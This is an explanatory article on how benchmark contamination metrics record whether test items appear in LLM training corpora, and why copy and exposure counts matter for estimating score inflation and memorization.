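# Counting duplicate occurrences versus mere presence in contamination metrics

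## What contamination metrics record about a benchmark item

Contamination is the appearance of benchmark questions in a language model's training data. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, used to test models. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, so some of the questions end up in the training data. A contamination metric is a procedure for identifying those questions. These metrics usually record whether a question appears in the training data, but not how often.

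Suppose one benchmark question appears in the training data once, in a forum post, and another appears 200 times because websites copied it from each other. The standard metrics give both the same label. Whether that is right depends on what the label will be used for and whether the other 199 copies change how the model does on the test.

A training corpus is the collection of documents used to train a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model to predict each next token better. A benchmark item is one question or problem with its reference answer. If the corpus contains the item, training makes the model more likely to produce the item's wording, and perhaps its answer. A right answer on the test is then weaker evidence that the model can solve problems of that kind. Score inflation is the model's score minus the score it would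 have had without contamination.

Observing that second score requires retraining the model on a cleaned corpus, which is very expensive for a large model. Developers mostly label the items after training and compare scores between groups. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this post-hoc analysis and concede that it can only show a correlation.

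### From matching text to a label

Nearly all the metrics look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that an item shares with the corpus. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with n = 3, in which the item is the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics".

1. Cut the item into n-grams. Twelve words give ten overlapping 3-grams.
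2. Look each one up in the corpus. Say three of them turn up: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how".
3. Compute the share of the item that matched. By n-grams it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. By words that lie inside some matching n-gram it is 7 out of 12, or 58%.
4. Compare the share with a threshold, and label the item contaminated if it is over.

Real metrics use longer runs, typically 8 to 13 words or tokens, because three-word runs match almost anywhere.

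The pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues print loses information about frequency at step 2. The program loads the benchmark's n-grams into a lookup table, reads through the corpus, and marks each of those n-grams that it finds. Further occurrences don't change the mark, so later steps can use only whether each n-gram appeared in the corpus.

Most later rules are modeled on those of three developers. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is the crudest. An item is "dirty" if any of its n-grams matches any training document, regardless of how many copies there are or how much of the item matches. OpenAI chose n for each benchmark based on how short its items were, from 8 to 13 words for ordinary text, and ignored case and punctuation. The toy sentence would be dirty under this rule if n = 3 were allowed.

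Google's rule for PaLM counts an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur at least once in the training data, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its own model. The toy sentence, at 30%, would count as clean. Because the rule checks only whether each 8-gram occurs at least once, it does not record how many times each one occurs.

Meta's rule for Llama 2 counts a token as contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that occurs in both the item and the corpus, with up to four mismatches allowed so that small formatting differences don't hide a copy. The item's contamination percentage is the share of its tokens that are contaminated. Items under 20% are "clean" and items at 80% or above are "dirty". Meta also scores the complement of each group ("not clean" and "not dirty"), which makes four overlapping subsets. The toy sentence, at 58%, is neither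 clean nor dirty. Meta was also concerned that the matching runs might come from scattered documents that never contained the item in one piece, so it repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of up to 50 tokens. At every minimum length, the metric records whether a run occurs in the corpus, not how many times.

The percentages in the PaLM and Llama 2 rules measure how much of an item matched the corpus, not how many times it appears there. An item scores 100% whether the corpus contains one complete copy of it or 200. PaLM's rule counts an item as clean if only 60% of its 8-grams are in the corpus, even if each of those appears 200 times, but as contaminated if the whole item appears once.

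Developers could add the count back to contamination metrics, and a few researchers have tried. Singh and colleagues tested a minimum count, which ignores matches that occur too rarely. Zhang and colleagues tried filtering and weighting matches by frequency but dropped the idea because the effect did not seem large enough to justify the complication. Their decision is only weak evidence against using counts, because they were trying to standardise overlap statistics, not measure how overlap affected test scores.

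An item's copy count, the number of times it occurs in the stored corpus, can differ from its exposure count, the number of times the model trains on it. The exposure count is copies multiplied by passes over the data that contains them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only 0.44 passes over its filtered web crawl. One copy in Wikipedia therefore meant three or four exposures, while one copy in the web crawl had a less than even chance of producing any. OpenAI searched the full corpus for benchmark items, so it could label an item dirty even if the model had never trained on it.

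### Deleting text and estimating inflation

Whether the missing count matters depends on how a developer uses the labels. They can be used before training to delete benchmark text from the corpus, or after training to estimate how much contamination raised the scores.

A developer who wants to delete a benchmark item from training data usually only needs to know whether it is present, because every copy will be removed and a false positive only loses some harmless text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 removed each matching 13-gram with a window of 200 characters around it, dropped leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and discarded any document that split into more than ten pieces. The filter did use a count to exempt 13-grams that matched more than ten documents, which OpenAI judged to be mostly stock phrases. A bug let some overlaps through, and because retraining was too expensive, OpenAI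 labelled benchmark items afterwards instead.

Estimating inflation differs from deciding what to delete because the size of the effect matters, and one copy of an item probably doesn't always have the same effect as 200. A rule that suits deletion can also be a poor fit in other ways. OpenAI made its any-match rule over-cautious so that the items left unflagged would almost certainly be clean. The rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. When the researchers inspected the overlaps, they found the source passages in the corpus but none of the questions and answers, so a flag was almost no evidence that the model had learned the answers.

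### Estimated performance gain

The usual way to turn labels into an estimate of inflation is the estimated performance gain, or EPG. Singh and colleagues gave it the name, though OpenAI had already made essentially the same comparison for GPT-3. It is defined as

EPG = accuracy on the whole benchmark − accuracy on the clean subset

where the clean subset is the set of items that the metric leaves unflagged. For an invented benchmark of 1,000 items:

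- Whole benchmark: 620 of 1,000 correct, or 62%.
- Clean subset: 464 of 800 correct, or 58%.
- EPG: 62 − 58 = 4 percentage points.

The model must then have got 156 of the 200 flagged items right, or 78%. EPG also equals the flagged share of the benchmark times the gap in accuracy between flagged and clean items, here 0.2 × (78 − 58) = 4. A few flagged items therefore can't produce a large EPG however well the model does on them, which is why Singh and colleagues prefer it to a plain comparison of the two groups. The two questions from the beginning, one with a single copy and the other with 200, are both averaged into the same 78%, which hides any difference between them.

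EPG equals score inflation only if the clean items really are clean and the flagged items, had they stayed out of the corpus, would have been exactly as hard for the model as the clean ones. Suppose the 200 flagged items in the example were easier than the rest, and the model would have got 70% of them right anyway. The true inflation is then 0.2 × (78 − 70) = 1.6 points, and the other 2.4 points of the EPG come from the flagged items being easier.

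OpenAI thought this happened with a real benchmark, PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. GPT-3 scored 82.3% overall and 79.3% on the clean subset, an EPG of 3 points. The overlap rule had flagged 526 of the 1,838 items. But a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, and the test set came out after OpenAI had assembled the corpus. The corpus did contain some of the web pages that the benchmark's writers had drawn on. OpenAI suspected that items copied from web pages were simply easier, but could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk. The error can also go in the other direction. On QuAC, a question-answering benchmark, only 38 of 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored 54.1 on those against 44.3 overall. Taken at face value, the resulting EPG of −9.8 means that contamination lowered the model's score by almost ten points.

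Later reports repeat the caveat more often than they address it. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which reused the GPT-3 rule, warned again that the clean subset may not come from the same distribution as the whole. Meta went further for Llama 2, counting a benchmark as affected by contamination only if all four subsets differed from the expected average by more than two standard errors. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, met this criterion for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 80.0% on clean items, 92.2% on dirty ones, and about 82.5% overall. The criterion guards well against noise but doesn't account for difficulty, since dirty items that happened to be easier would produce the same pattern.

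Items labelled clean can also be contaminated. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a corpus in which they had planted every item of the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, with its answer. The score rose from 9.07 to 11.45. They then sorted the items with a Llama 2-style rule. The "clean" items scored low, at 9.92, but the "dirty" ones scored 10.21, below the 11.37 for all the other items. A developer looking for Meta's pattern would have found no contamination, although the model had trained on the entire test. The subsets were the same size for the contaminated model and an uncontaminated one, so the labels apparently ignored the planted copies. This makes the test harsh, but a developer whose search misses copies would have the same problem with their labels.

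*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that the developers of both GPT-3 and PaLM concluded that the gap between clean and contaminated items was mostly small. Singh and colleagues attribute small EPGs to the labelling rules. When they chose the metric and threshold separately for each model and benchmark, the largest Llama 1 model had EPGs of 18 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and 25 on the reasoning benchmark Big Bench Hard. Their method treats a larger EPG as the sign of a better metric, but they acknowledge that searching through enough rules may lead to one that picks out easy items.

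### Who publishes overlap figures

Most developers have published nothing that would let a reader check any of this. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers, including only models with results published before 1 September 2024, and found usable overlap information for nine. Four developers (EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode) had opened their training data. Five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published figures and a method, though three of them supplied some or all of this information only after the researchers asked. Of the other 21 models, 20 had no overlap analysis, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had too little detail about the method. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) similarly reports that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed pre-training corpus. Both reviews are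 about two years old and include none of today's leading models.

Most of the published figures use presence rules like the ones above. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character snippets from each item and checked whether any of them appeared in the training data. Meta's analysis of Llama 3.1 uses 8-grams that occur at least once, with a threshold chosen for each benchmark by estimated performance gain (EPG). Alibaba's clean subset for Qwen2 excludes every item that shares a 13-gram with the training data. None of these results includes a copy count. An outsider would need the corpus to count copies, and only four of the 30 developers in the survey had released theirs.

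## Counting copies in a training corpus

Before counting copies of a benchmark item, a developer has to decide what counts as a copy. N-grams are the easiest unit to count because contamination searches already look for them. But an item contains many n-grams, and some may be far more common than the item itself.

A hypothetical 50-word multiple-choice item contains 38 overlapping 13-grams. The first is the exam instruction "Choose the one answer that best completes the sentence or answers the question." If 40,000 documents in the corpus contain this instruction but only two contain the rest of the item, the average 13-gram in the item occurs in more than 1,000 documents, although the corpus holds just two copies of the full item.

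The count of the rarest 13-gram is a better guide to the number of complete copies. Every complete copy contains all 38 of the item's 13-grams, so there can't be more copies than occurrences of the rarest one. There can be fewer if the matches come from scattered documents, a concern Meta raised with Llama 2, so the developer has to count whole items by checking that the 13-grams occur together.

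People rarely write the same 13 words by chance. If thousands of documents share an n-gram, people have usually copied it, and they mostly copy things like legal notices, famous quotations and standard instructions. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives examples from tests, including "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a set of answer options without its punctuation. A match on that string shows only that a document contains some multiple-choice question.

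### Frequency ceilings and rarity weights

Some developers deal with boilerplate by setting a frequency ceiling, the number of occurrences above which an n-gram match no longer counts. GPT-3's filter exempted 13-grams found in more than ten documents. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI wanted the model to learn most of the exempted text.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used almost the same cutoff in *MultiSynt/MT*. They built a training corpus by translating 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, and checked the English originals for runs of 8 to 13 tokens shared with 32 benchmarks. They treated a document as contaminated only if the matching runs occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus.

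A ceiling can make the filter miss the items with the most copies. If 200 web pages reproduce an item, each of its 13-grams occurs in at least 200 documents. With a ceiling of ten, the filter ignores every match and leaves all 200 copies in the corpus, although it would have deleted them if there had been only three. OpenAI's inspection doesn't rule this out, because it found only that most of the frequent 13-grams were harmless. Removing duplicate pages before the search lowers the risk, but it doesn't help with an item that many different pages quote.

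Because of the ceiling, Idahl and colleagues could also learn little about the most-copied items from a training experiment. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the English text, once with the flagged documents and once without, and the scores on five benchmarks stayed level throughout. But if an item had ten or more copies, the ceiling would have kept it in both training sets.

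A developer can instead identify boilerplate by its wording. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduced an open training dataset, used text patterns to drop exam instructions and formatting debris from its list of benchmark 13-grams. It also dropped every 13-gram that a benchmark's test questions share with its own training questions. Neither step depends on how often an item occurs in the corpus, so a widely copied item stays on the list. However, someone has to think of the patterns in advance.

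Rarity weighting keeps the common n-grams but makes them count for less. The research institute AI2 does this in Decon, an open tool that it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open models. Decon compares a stretch of a training document with a benchmark item and computes

overlap = (total weight of the item's n-grams found in the document) ÷ (total weight of all the item's n-grams)

where each n-gram's weight is its inverse document frequency, a number that is larger for rarer n-grams. Suppose an item has ten n-grams, four common ones with a weight of 1 and six rare ones with a weight of 5, for a total of 34. A document that contains only the four common ones has an overlap of 4/34, or 12%, where an unweighted share would be 40%. A document that contains only the six rare ones has an overlap of 30/34, or 88%, instead of 60%.

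This avoids the problem with ceilings, because extra copies can't make an item disappear. A complete copy has an overlap of 100% whatever the weights are, since the numerator and denominator are equal. Decon calculates the weights when it indexes the benchmarks, before it reads the training data, so an n-gram seems to count as common if many benchmark items share it, not if it appears often in the corpus.

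Decon calculates overlap separately for the question, the answer, and the accompanying passage if there is one. For an item with no passage, the question makes up 75% of the final score and the answer 25%, before some adjustments for length. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used Decon with 8-token n-grams instead of the default 5 and removed every document that scored at least 0.85. Under these weights, a document that copies a question perfectly but omits the answer scores 0.75 and stays in the corpus. Whether it should stay depends on how much such copies raise benchmark scores.

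### Near-copies

A few small edits can hide a copy from an exact search. If someone changes the 13th, 26th and 39th words of the 50-word item, no unbroken run of 13 original words is left, so a 13-gram search finds nothing, although 47 of the 50 words are the same. A search for shorter n-grams can still find the copy, because 19 of the item's 43 8-grams and 31 of its 46 5-grams are unchanged, but it also produces more accidental matches.

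Whether to count a near-copy depends on whether training on it has much the same effect as training on an exact copy. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested this by planting artificial sequences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some sequences were repeated word for word, while others had a few tokens replaced in each repetition. An attacker then used the model to try to tell the planted sequences from similar ones that were not in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.90 for exact repetitions and 0.87 when four tokens differed. In later experiments, the effect of one near-copy could be equivalent to as much as 0.8 of an exact copy.

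A developer could use that figure as a weight. An item with three exact copies and five near-copies would then have a count of up to 3 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, where an exact search would find 3. But 0.8 is the top of the range, and heavier edits lower it. The figure also measures how well a model memorizes wording, not how much its test score rises.

A paraphrase may share no long n-grams with the original, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search misses paraphrased and translated items. Researchers can look for these with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes such a search of Olmo 3's training data. The researchers found passages with the same meaning for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and exact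 duplicates for half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic.

It isn't obvious how to count paraphrases. Shilov and his coauthors found that memorization depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning, so a paraphrase probably does little to help a model recite an item, though the model could still learn the answer from it. There is also no natural point at which a similar problem stops being a copy. To improve the model's mathematics, Olmo 3's developers generated 100 new problems, with worked solutions, from each problem in the MATH dataset. Some of these may differ from the original only in their numbers, and others may share just a method. The total depends heavily on which variants the researcher counts as copies, so it makes sense to report paraphrases separately from exact copies.

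### One item in five documents

Suppose the corpus contains five documents related to the 50-word item:

- an exact copy
- a copy of the 40-word question without the answer
- a copy with the three edited words
- a paraphrase of the question and answer
- an unrelated exam that opens with the same 13-word instruction, as 40,000 other documents do

The table shows which of these count as copies under five rules. The second rule adds a ceiling of ten documents to the first. The third is the 70% threshold that Google used for PaLM. The fourth is a Decon-style score that uses 8-grams and weights them all equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

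| Document | Any shared 13-gram | Any shared 13-gram, with ceiling | At least 70% of 8-grams | Decon-style score of at least 0.85 | Same meaning, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes (100%) | Yes (1.00) | Yes |
| Question only | Yes | Yes | Yes (77%) | No (0.75) | No |
| Edited copy | No | No | No (44%) | No (0.59) | Yes |
| Paraphrase | No | No | No (0%) | No (0.00) | Yes |
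| Shared instruction | Yes | No | No (14%) | No (0.14) | No |
| **Count** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **3** |

For simplicity, the first column leaves out the other 40,000 documents with the instruction, which would bring the count to over 40,000. Without them, the first and last rules produce the same count, but the exact copy is the only document that both include. A copy count is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes the counting rule.

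If 15 more websites reproduced the exact copy, four of the five counts would rise by 15. The count with the ceiling would fall to zero, because every 13-gram in the item would occur in more than ten documents.

### Software that can count

Metrics record only presence partly because some text-matching software can't count occurrences. A common choice is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks whether all of that n-gram's bits are 1. Adding the same n-gram again sets the same bits to 1, so the filter is identical whether the n-gram was added once or 200 times.

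In return, the filter needs only about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per n-gram, whatever the n-gram's length, where p is the chance that it wrongly reports a match. For p = 1/1,000, this comes to 14.4 bits per n-gram, or 180 gigabytes for 100 billion n-grams. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) tested filters of various sizes for removing duplicate text from web crawls and chose one of about this size. The job took 37 minutes with that filter.

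A filter that is too small produces many false matches. Gowtham and colleagues sized theirs for 30 billion n-grams, and it took up only 50 gigabytes, but by the end of the run 91% of its bits were 1. A false match happens when all of an n-gram's bits are 1 by coincidence. With ten hash functions, the standard number for the intended error rate of 0.1%, the chance of that is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%.

A hash set stores the n-grams themselves or a fixed-length code for each. It makes fewer false matches than a Bloom filter but usually takes more memory, and it too records only whether an n-gram is present. Adding a counter to each entry records how often the n-gram occurs, and the counters take little memory if the entries come from the benchmarks and not from the corpus. A million benchmark n-grams would need about 4 megabytes of counters. A developer who already scans the corpus for benchmark text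 could therefore count n-gram matches with almost no extra memory or computation. To count items, the developer also needs to record which document each match came from, as K2-Horizon's developers did.

A scan of this kind only covers benchmarks that the developer chose beforehand. A suffix array indexes the corpus itself, so anyone can later count a string of any length. It is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Sorting puts the entries that begin with "ana" next to each other, in second and third place, so "ana" occurs twice. The software finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion tokens. It then calculates the count from their positions in the list, without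 reading the entries in between.

The main drawback is storage, because the array needs a pointer for every token. For a trillion tokens, each pointer takes at least 5 bytes, so the pointers fill at least 5 terabytes, and the software also needs the text. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that works this way. But its developers used a Bloom filter to remove evaluation text from their own data, because they needed to know only whether the text was there. They discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams appeared in the evaluation data. That rule catches documents that are almost entirely test material, but it would miss a benchmark question in the middle of a long web page.

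An FM-index produces the same counts from a compressed and rearranged version of the text. It matches the search string from last character to first, and each character narrows the range of possible matches. The width of the final range is the count. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) applies the method to 45.6 terabytes of text, which anyone can search through a web page or an API. The index is less than half the size of the text, but searches are slower than with a suffix array. The developers searched three large corpora for 24 benchmarks and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the benchmarks.

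Both kinds of index count exact strings. If a website has changed one word of an item, a search for the whole item will miss that copy, and the user has to search for fragments and work out which ones belong together.

### From copies to exposures

To get from copies to exposures for an item that appears in several sources, a developer has to add up the sources separately. The expected exposure count is

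E = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₖpₖ

where c is the number of copies in each source and p is the number of passes that training makes over that source. For GPT-3, OpenAI published these passes:

| Source | Tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

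Suppose an item has five copies in Common Crawl, two in WebText2 (a collection of web pages) and one in Wikipedia. Its expected exposure count is 5 × 0.44 + 2 × 2.9 + 1 × 3.4 = 11.4. A second item has all eight of its copies in Common Crawl, so its expected exposure count is 8 × 0.44 = 3.5. Both items have a copy count of eight, but the model trains on the first more than three times as often.

E is an average, so the true number can differ from it when a source has a fractional number of passes. OpenAI sampled each source without replacement until the source ran out, so a document in Common Crawl had a 44% chance of appearing once and a 56% chance of not appearing at all. If an item has five copies there and each is sampled independently, the probability that the model trains on none of them is 0.56⁵, or about 6%.

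The published rates are also approximate. In OpenAI's table, WebText2 makes up 22% of a 300-billion-token training run, or 66 billion tokens. Since the source has 19 billion tokens, that is 3.5 passes rather than the published 2.9. Using 3.5 would raise the first item's exposure count from 11.4 to 12.6.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, changes the copy counts in the formula. Its effect on an item's count depends on whether the copies come from duplicate pages or from different pages that quote the same item. *Olmo 3* describes three stages of deduplication, which together cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion.

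1. The first stage keeps one copy of each group of identical documents. An item that appears on 200 identical pages goes from 200 copies to one.
2. The second removes near-identical documents, those that share about 80% of their short n-grams. The developers ran it separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so near-identical pages in different parts all survive. If they assigned pages to parts at random, 20 near-identical versions of a page would leave about 15.
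3. The third looks for passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, that occur more than once within one of 56 parts. *Olmo 3* describes removing every occurrence of such a passage. A long item could therefore go from two copies to none, while an item with a single copy would stay.

A short question that 200 different forum pages quote can get through all three stages with 200 copies.

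Upsampling changes the number of passes in the formula. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages by topic and estimated quality, discarded the bottom 40% of each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times on average. After deduplication and upsampling, an item from the 200 identical pages has between zero and about seven exposures. The short question on 200 forum pages could have as many as about 1,400 if all the pages were in the top group, or none if all were in the bottom 40%. A copy count from the raw web crawl would be 200 for either item.

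The sum also has to include later training stages, which use smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. These stages can make the exposure count ambiguous. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the developers ran one of them twice from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and then averaged the two models. An item in that data is used once in each run, so it isn't clear whether the averaged model has had one exposure or two.

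### Copy counts from real corpora

*K2-Horizon* reports some of the more detailed counts. Across the benchmarks on which they report results, its developers removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. Each match pairs one training document with one benchmark item, so dividing the matches for a benchmark by its number of items gives the average number of documents that contain each item.

| Benchmark | Test items | Matches | Documents | Average documents per item |
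|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 117,227 | 66,296 | 8.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 5,852 | 3,818 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 5,218 | 966 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8,417 | 4,516 | 3.5 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. For MMLU, it assumes that the developers searched only for the test questions, which they state only for the other three benchmarks. If so, a ceiling of ten documents would probably have hidden some of the most-copied MMLU questions, since the average is 8.3 and the copies are unlikely to be spread evenly.

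The developers removed these documents before training, so the totals count copies in the collected data rather than copies the model saw during training. The totals also exclude two datasets in which the developers had found another 12,616 matches but had not finished removing them. Of the 197,149 matches in the table, 172,000 are nearly exact, scoring 0.95 or higher, so the totals probably include few heavily edited copies.

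The number of documents can be misleading without the number of matches. GSM8K's 5,218 matches come from 966 documents, an average of more than five per document, which suggests that some documents reproduce batches of its questions. Codeforces, a set of programming problems, has fewer matches (3,826) but almost four times as many documents (3,730). Some documents also count towards more than one benchmark. At least 10,000 matched both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder test that reuses some MMLU questions. Together, these two benchmarks account for 85% of all matches.

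Gowtham and colleagues found far less contamination when they ran Decon on 62 million web documents, with only 243 matching any of nine benchmarks. MMLU accounted for 117 of these documents and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, for 73. They also report 517 "contaminated evaluation instances", 322 of them from MMLU. If an instance is a document paired with an item, as in *K2-Horizon*, then 517 is the number of copies. If it is a distinct benchmark item, then 517 is the number of items present, regardless of how often each occurred.

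Idahl and colleagues flagged 34,969 of their 155 million web documents, or 0.02% (the paper prints 0.0002%, apparently by mistake). Per million documents, they flagged about ten times as many for MMLU as Gowtham and colleagues did, and about 17 times as many for HellaSwag. The corpora differ, and so do the rules. Idahl and colleagues needed only a single rare n-gram to flag a document, while Decon looks for most of an item. Two-thirds of the documents Idahl and colleagues flagged matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Many of those matches may be to the passages and not the questions, as OpenAI found with GPT-3's reading-comprehension benchmarks.

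None of these three reports breaks its totals down by item. An average of four documents per GSM8K question could mean that every question appears in four documents, or that 26 questions appear in 200 documents each and the rest in none. K2-Horizon's developers logged every line they removed, so they should be able to work out which it was.

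## How memorization grows with repetition

Extra copies of a benchmark item can raise a model's score only if the model retains something from them that it can use on the test. Most research on how repetition affects memorization uses ordinary text, such as web pages and books, and usually measures memorization by extraction. Researchers prompt a model with the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

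*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token prefix p followed directly by s, and the model produces exactly s when it is prompted with p and picks the most probable token at each step.

### Measurements from 2022

Carlini and his coauthors tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters, on its own training data. They grouped passages by copy count, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages of each length for each group, because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily duplicated text. They withheld the last 50 tokens of each passage and counted the passage as extracted only if the model reproduced all 50.

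Passages with a few copies rarely came out. From the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, the researchers extracted 53.6% of the passages with 100 copies. Across the groups the rise was log-linear:

share extracted ≈ a + b × log₂(copies)

where b is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. If b were 8, going from 10 copies to 20 would add 8 points, and so would going from 100 to 200. Each additional copy therefore adds less than the one before.

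Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much steeper rise. They let models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, and counted how often 100-character passages from the training data turned up. On average, a passage with ten copies turned up about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the models had matched the frequencies in their training data, it would have turned up ten times as often.

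These results are compatible because they measure different things. A passage can become 1,000 times more likely to appear unprompted and still be rare. In extraction tests, the model is given the preceding text and either passes or fails, so the share of passes can't exceed 100%. Extraction is more like a benchmark, where the prompt includes the question.

Kandpal and his coauthors also found that doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate of generation at every copy count. If the tenfold comparison reflects a steady trend, doubling the copies would have multiplied the rate by about eight. An exposure count multiplies copies by passes, so doubling either one changes it by the same amount. Their effects on memorization may differ, though, because only extra copies increase a passage's share of the training data.

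### Common text is often easy text

Passages with different copy counts also differ in content. Text that people copy a lot, like software licences and web page boilerplate, tends to be formulaic, so a model may complete it correctly without having memorized it.

To check whether the passages were simply easy to predict, Carlini and his coauthors gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Ease of prediction therefore explains only a small part of the overall result, but it can distort comparisons between particular copy counts. In T5, a family of models that learn by filling in blanks, passages with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of whitespace and were more extractable than passages with 159 to 196.

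A successful extraction does not prove contamination. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, distinguish extracting heavily copied text, defined as having at least six duplicates, from completing predictable patterns such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2". A model can complete such a pattern perfectly even if it never trained on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also describes models completing texts verbatim when those texts did not appear verbatim in their training data.

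The cleanest way to remove the confound is to keep the text the same and change the number of copies. Removing duplicates and retraining does this roughly. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, Carlini and his coauthors extracted 3.6% from a model trained on that corpus and 1.2% from one trained after exact deduplication. Kandpal and his coauthors found that a model trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text. The number of copies clearly matters, but these experiments changed the counts of many passages at once, so they can't show the shape of the curve relating memorization to the number of copies.

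Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tried to hold the text fixed without retraining any models by comparing two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose public corpora contain the same sentences in different numbers. If copies matter, a sentence should have a lower loss, meaning the model assigns it a higher probability, in the family with more copies. For 747 sentences from six novels, the rank correlation was only −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models of about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The signal was much stronger for 12 famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but famous lines are common in both corpora, so the comparison can't separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame.

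This is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. Nik Khah compared sentences only within the same novel to control for differences between authors, but this excluded most of the variation in copy counts, which was between novels. The sentences were also 10 to 16 words long, while Carlini and his coauthors supplied up to 450 tokens of context.

### Training with and without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured memory by comparing models that had trained on a document with models that had not:

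counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They measured accuracy as the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly from the preceding tokens. Training on one soup recipe raised accuracy on it by 58 percentage points. Training on a stock-options notice written from a template raised accuracy on it by only 4 points, because the models had already learned the template from other notices.

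On this measure, memorization falls with repetition. Among news articles with at least one near-copy in the dataset, the correlation between memorization and the number of near-copies was −0.39. This doesn't mean that repetition weakens memory, because if an article is one of 200 near-copies, the models trained "without" it still trained on about 50 of the other 199. The measure gives the effect of removing one document while its near-copies stay in the dataset, but score inflation depends on the effect of removing them all.

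Researchers can make that comparison by planting new text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training partly trained Pythia models with and without passages published after the original corpus was collected. After one exposure to a passage, in a batch of 128 training examples, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row. The researchers also examined passages that the finished model seemed to have memorized even though they were rare in its training data. All were templates, variants of more common text, predictable patterns or combinations of frequent phrases. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, cites the Hubble models as further evidence that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition.

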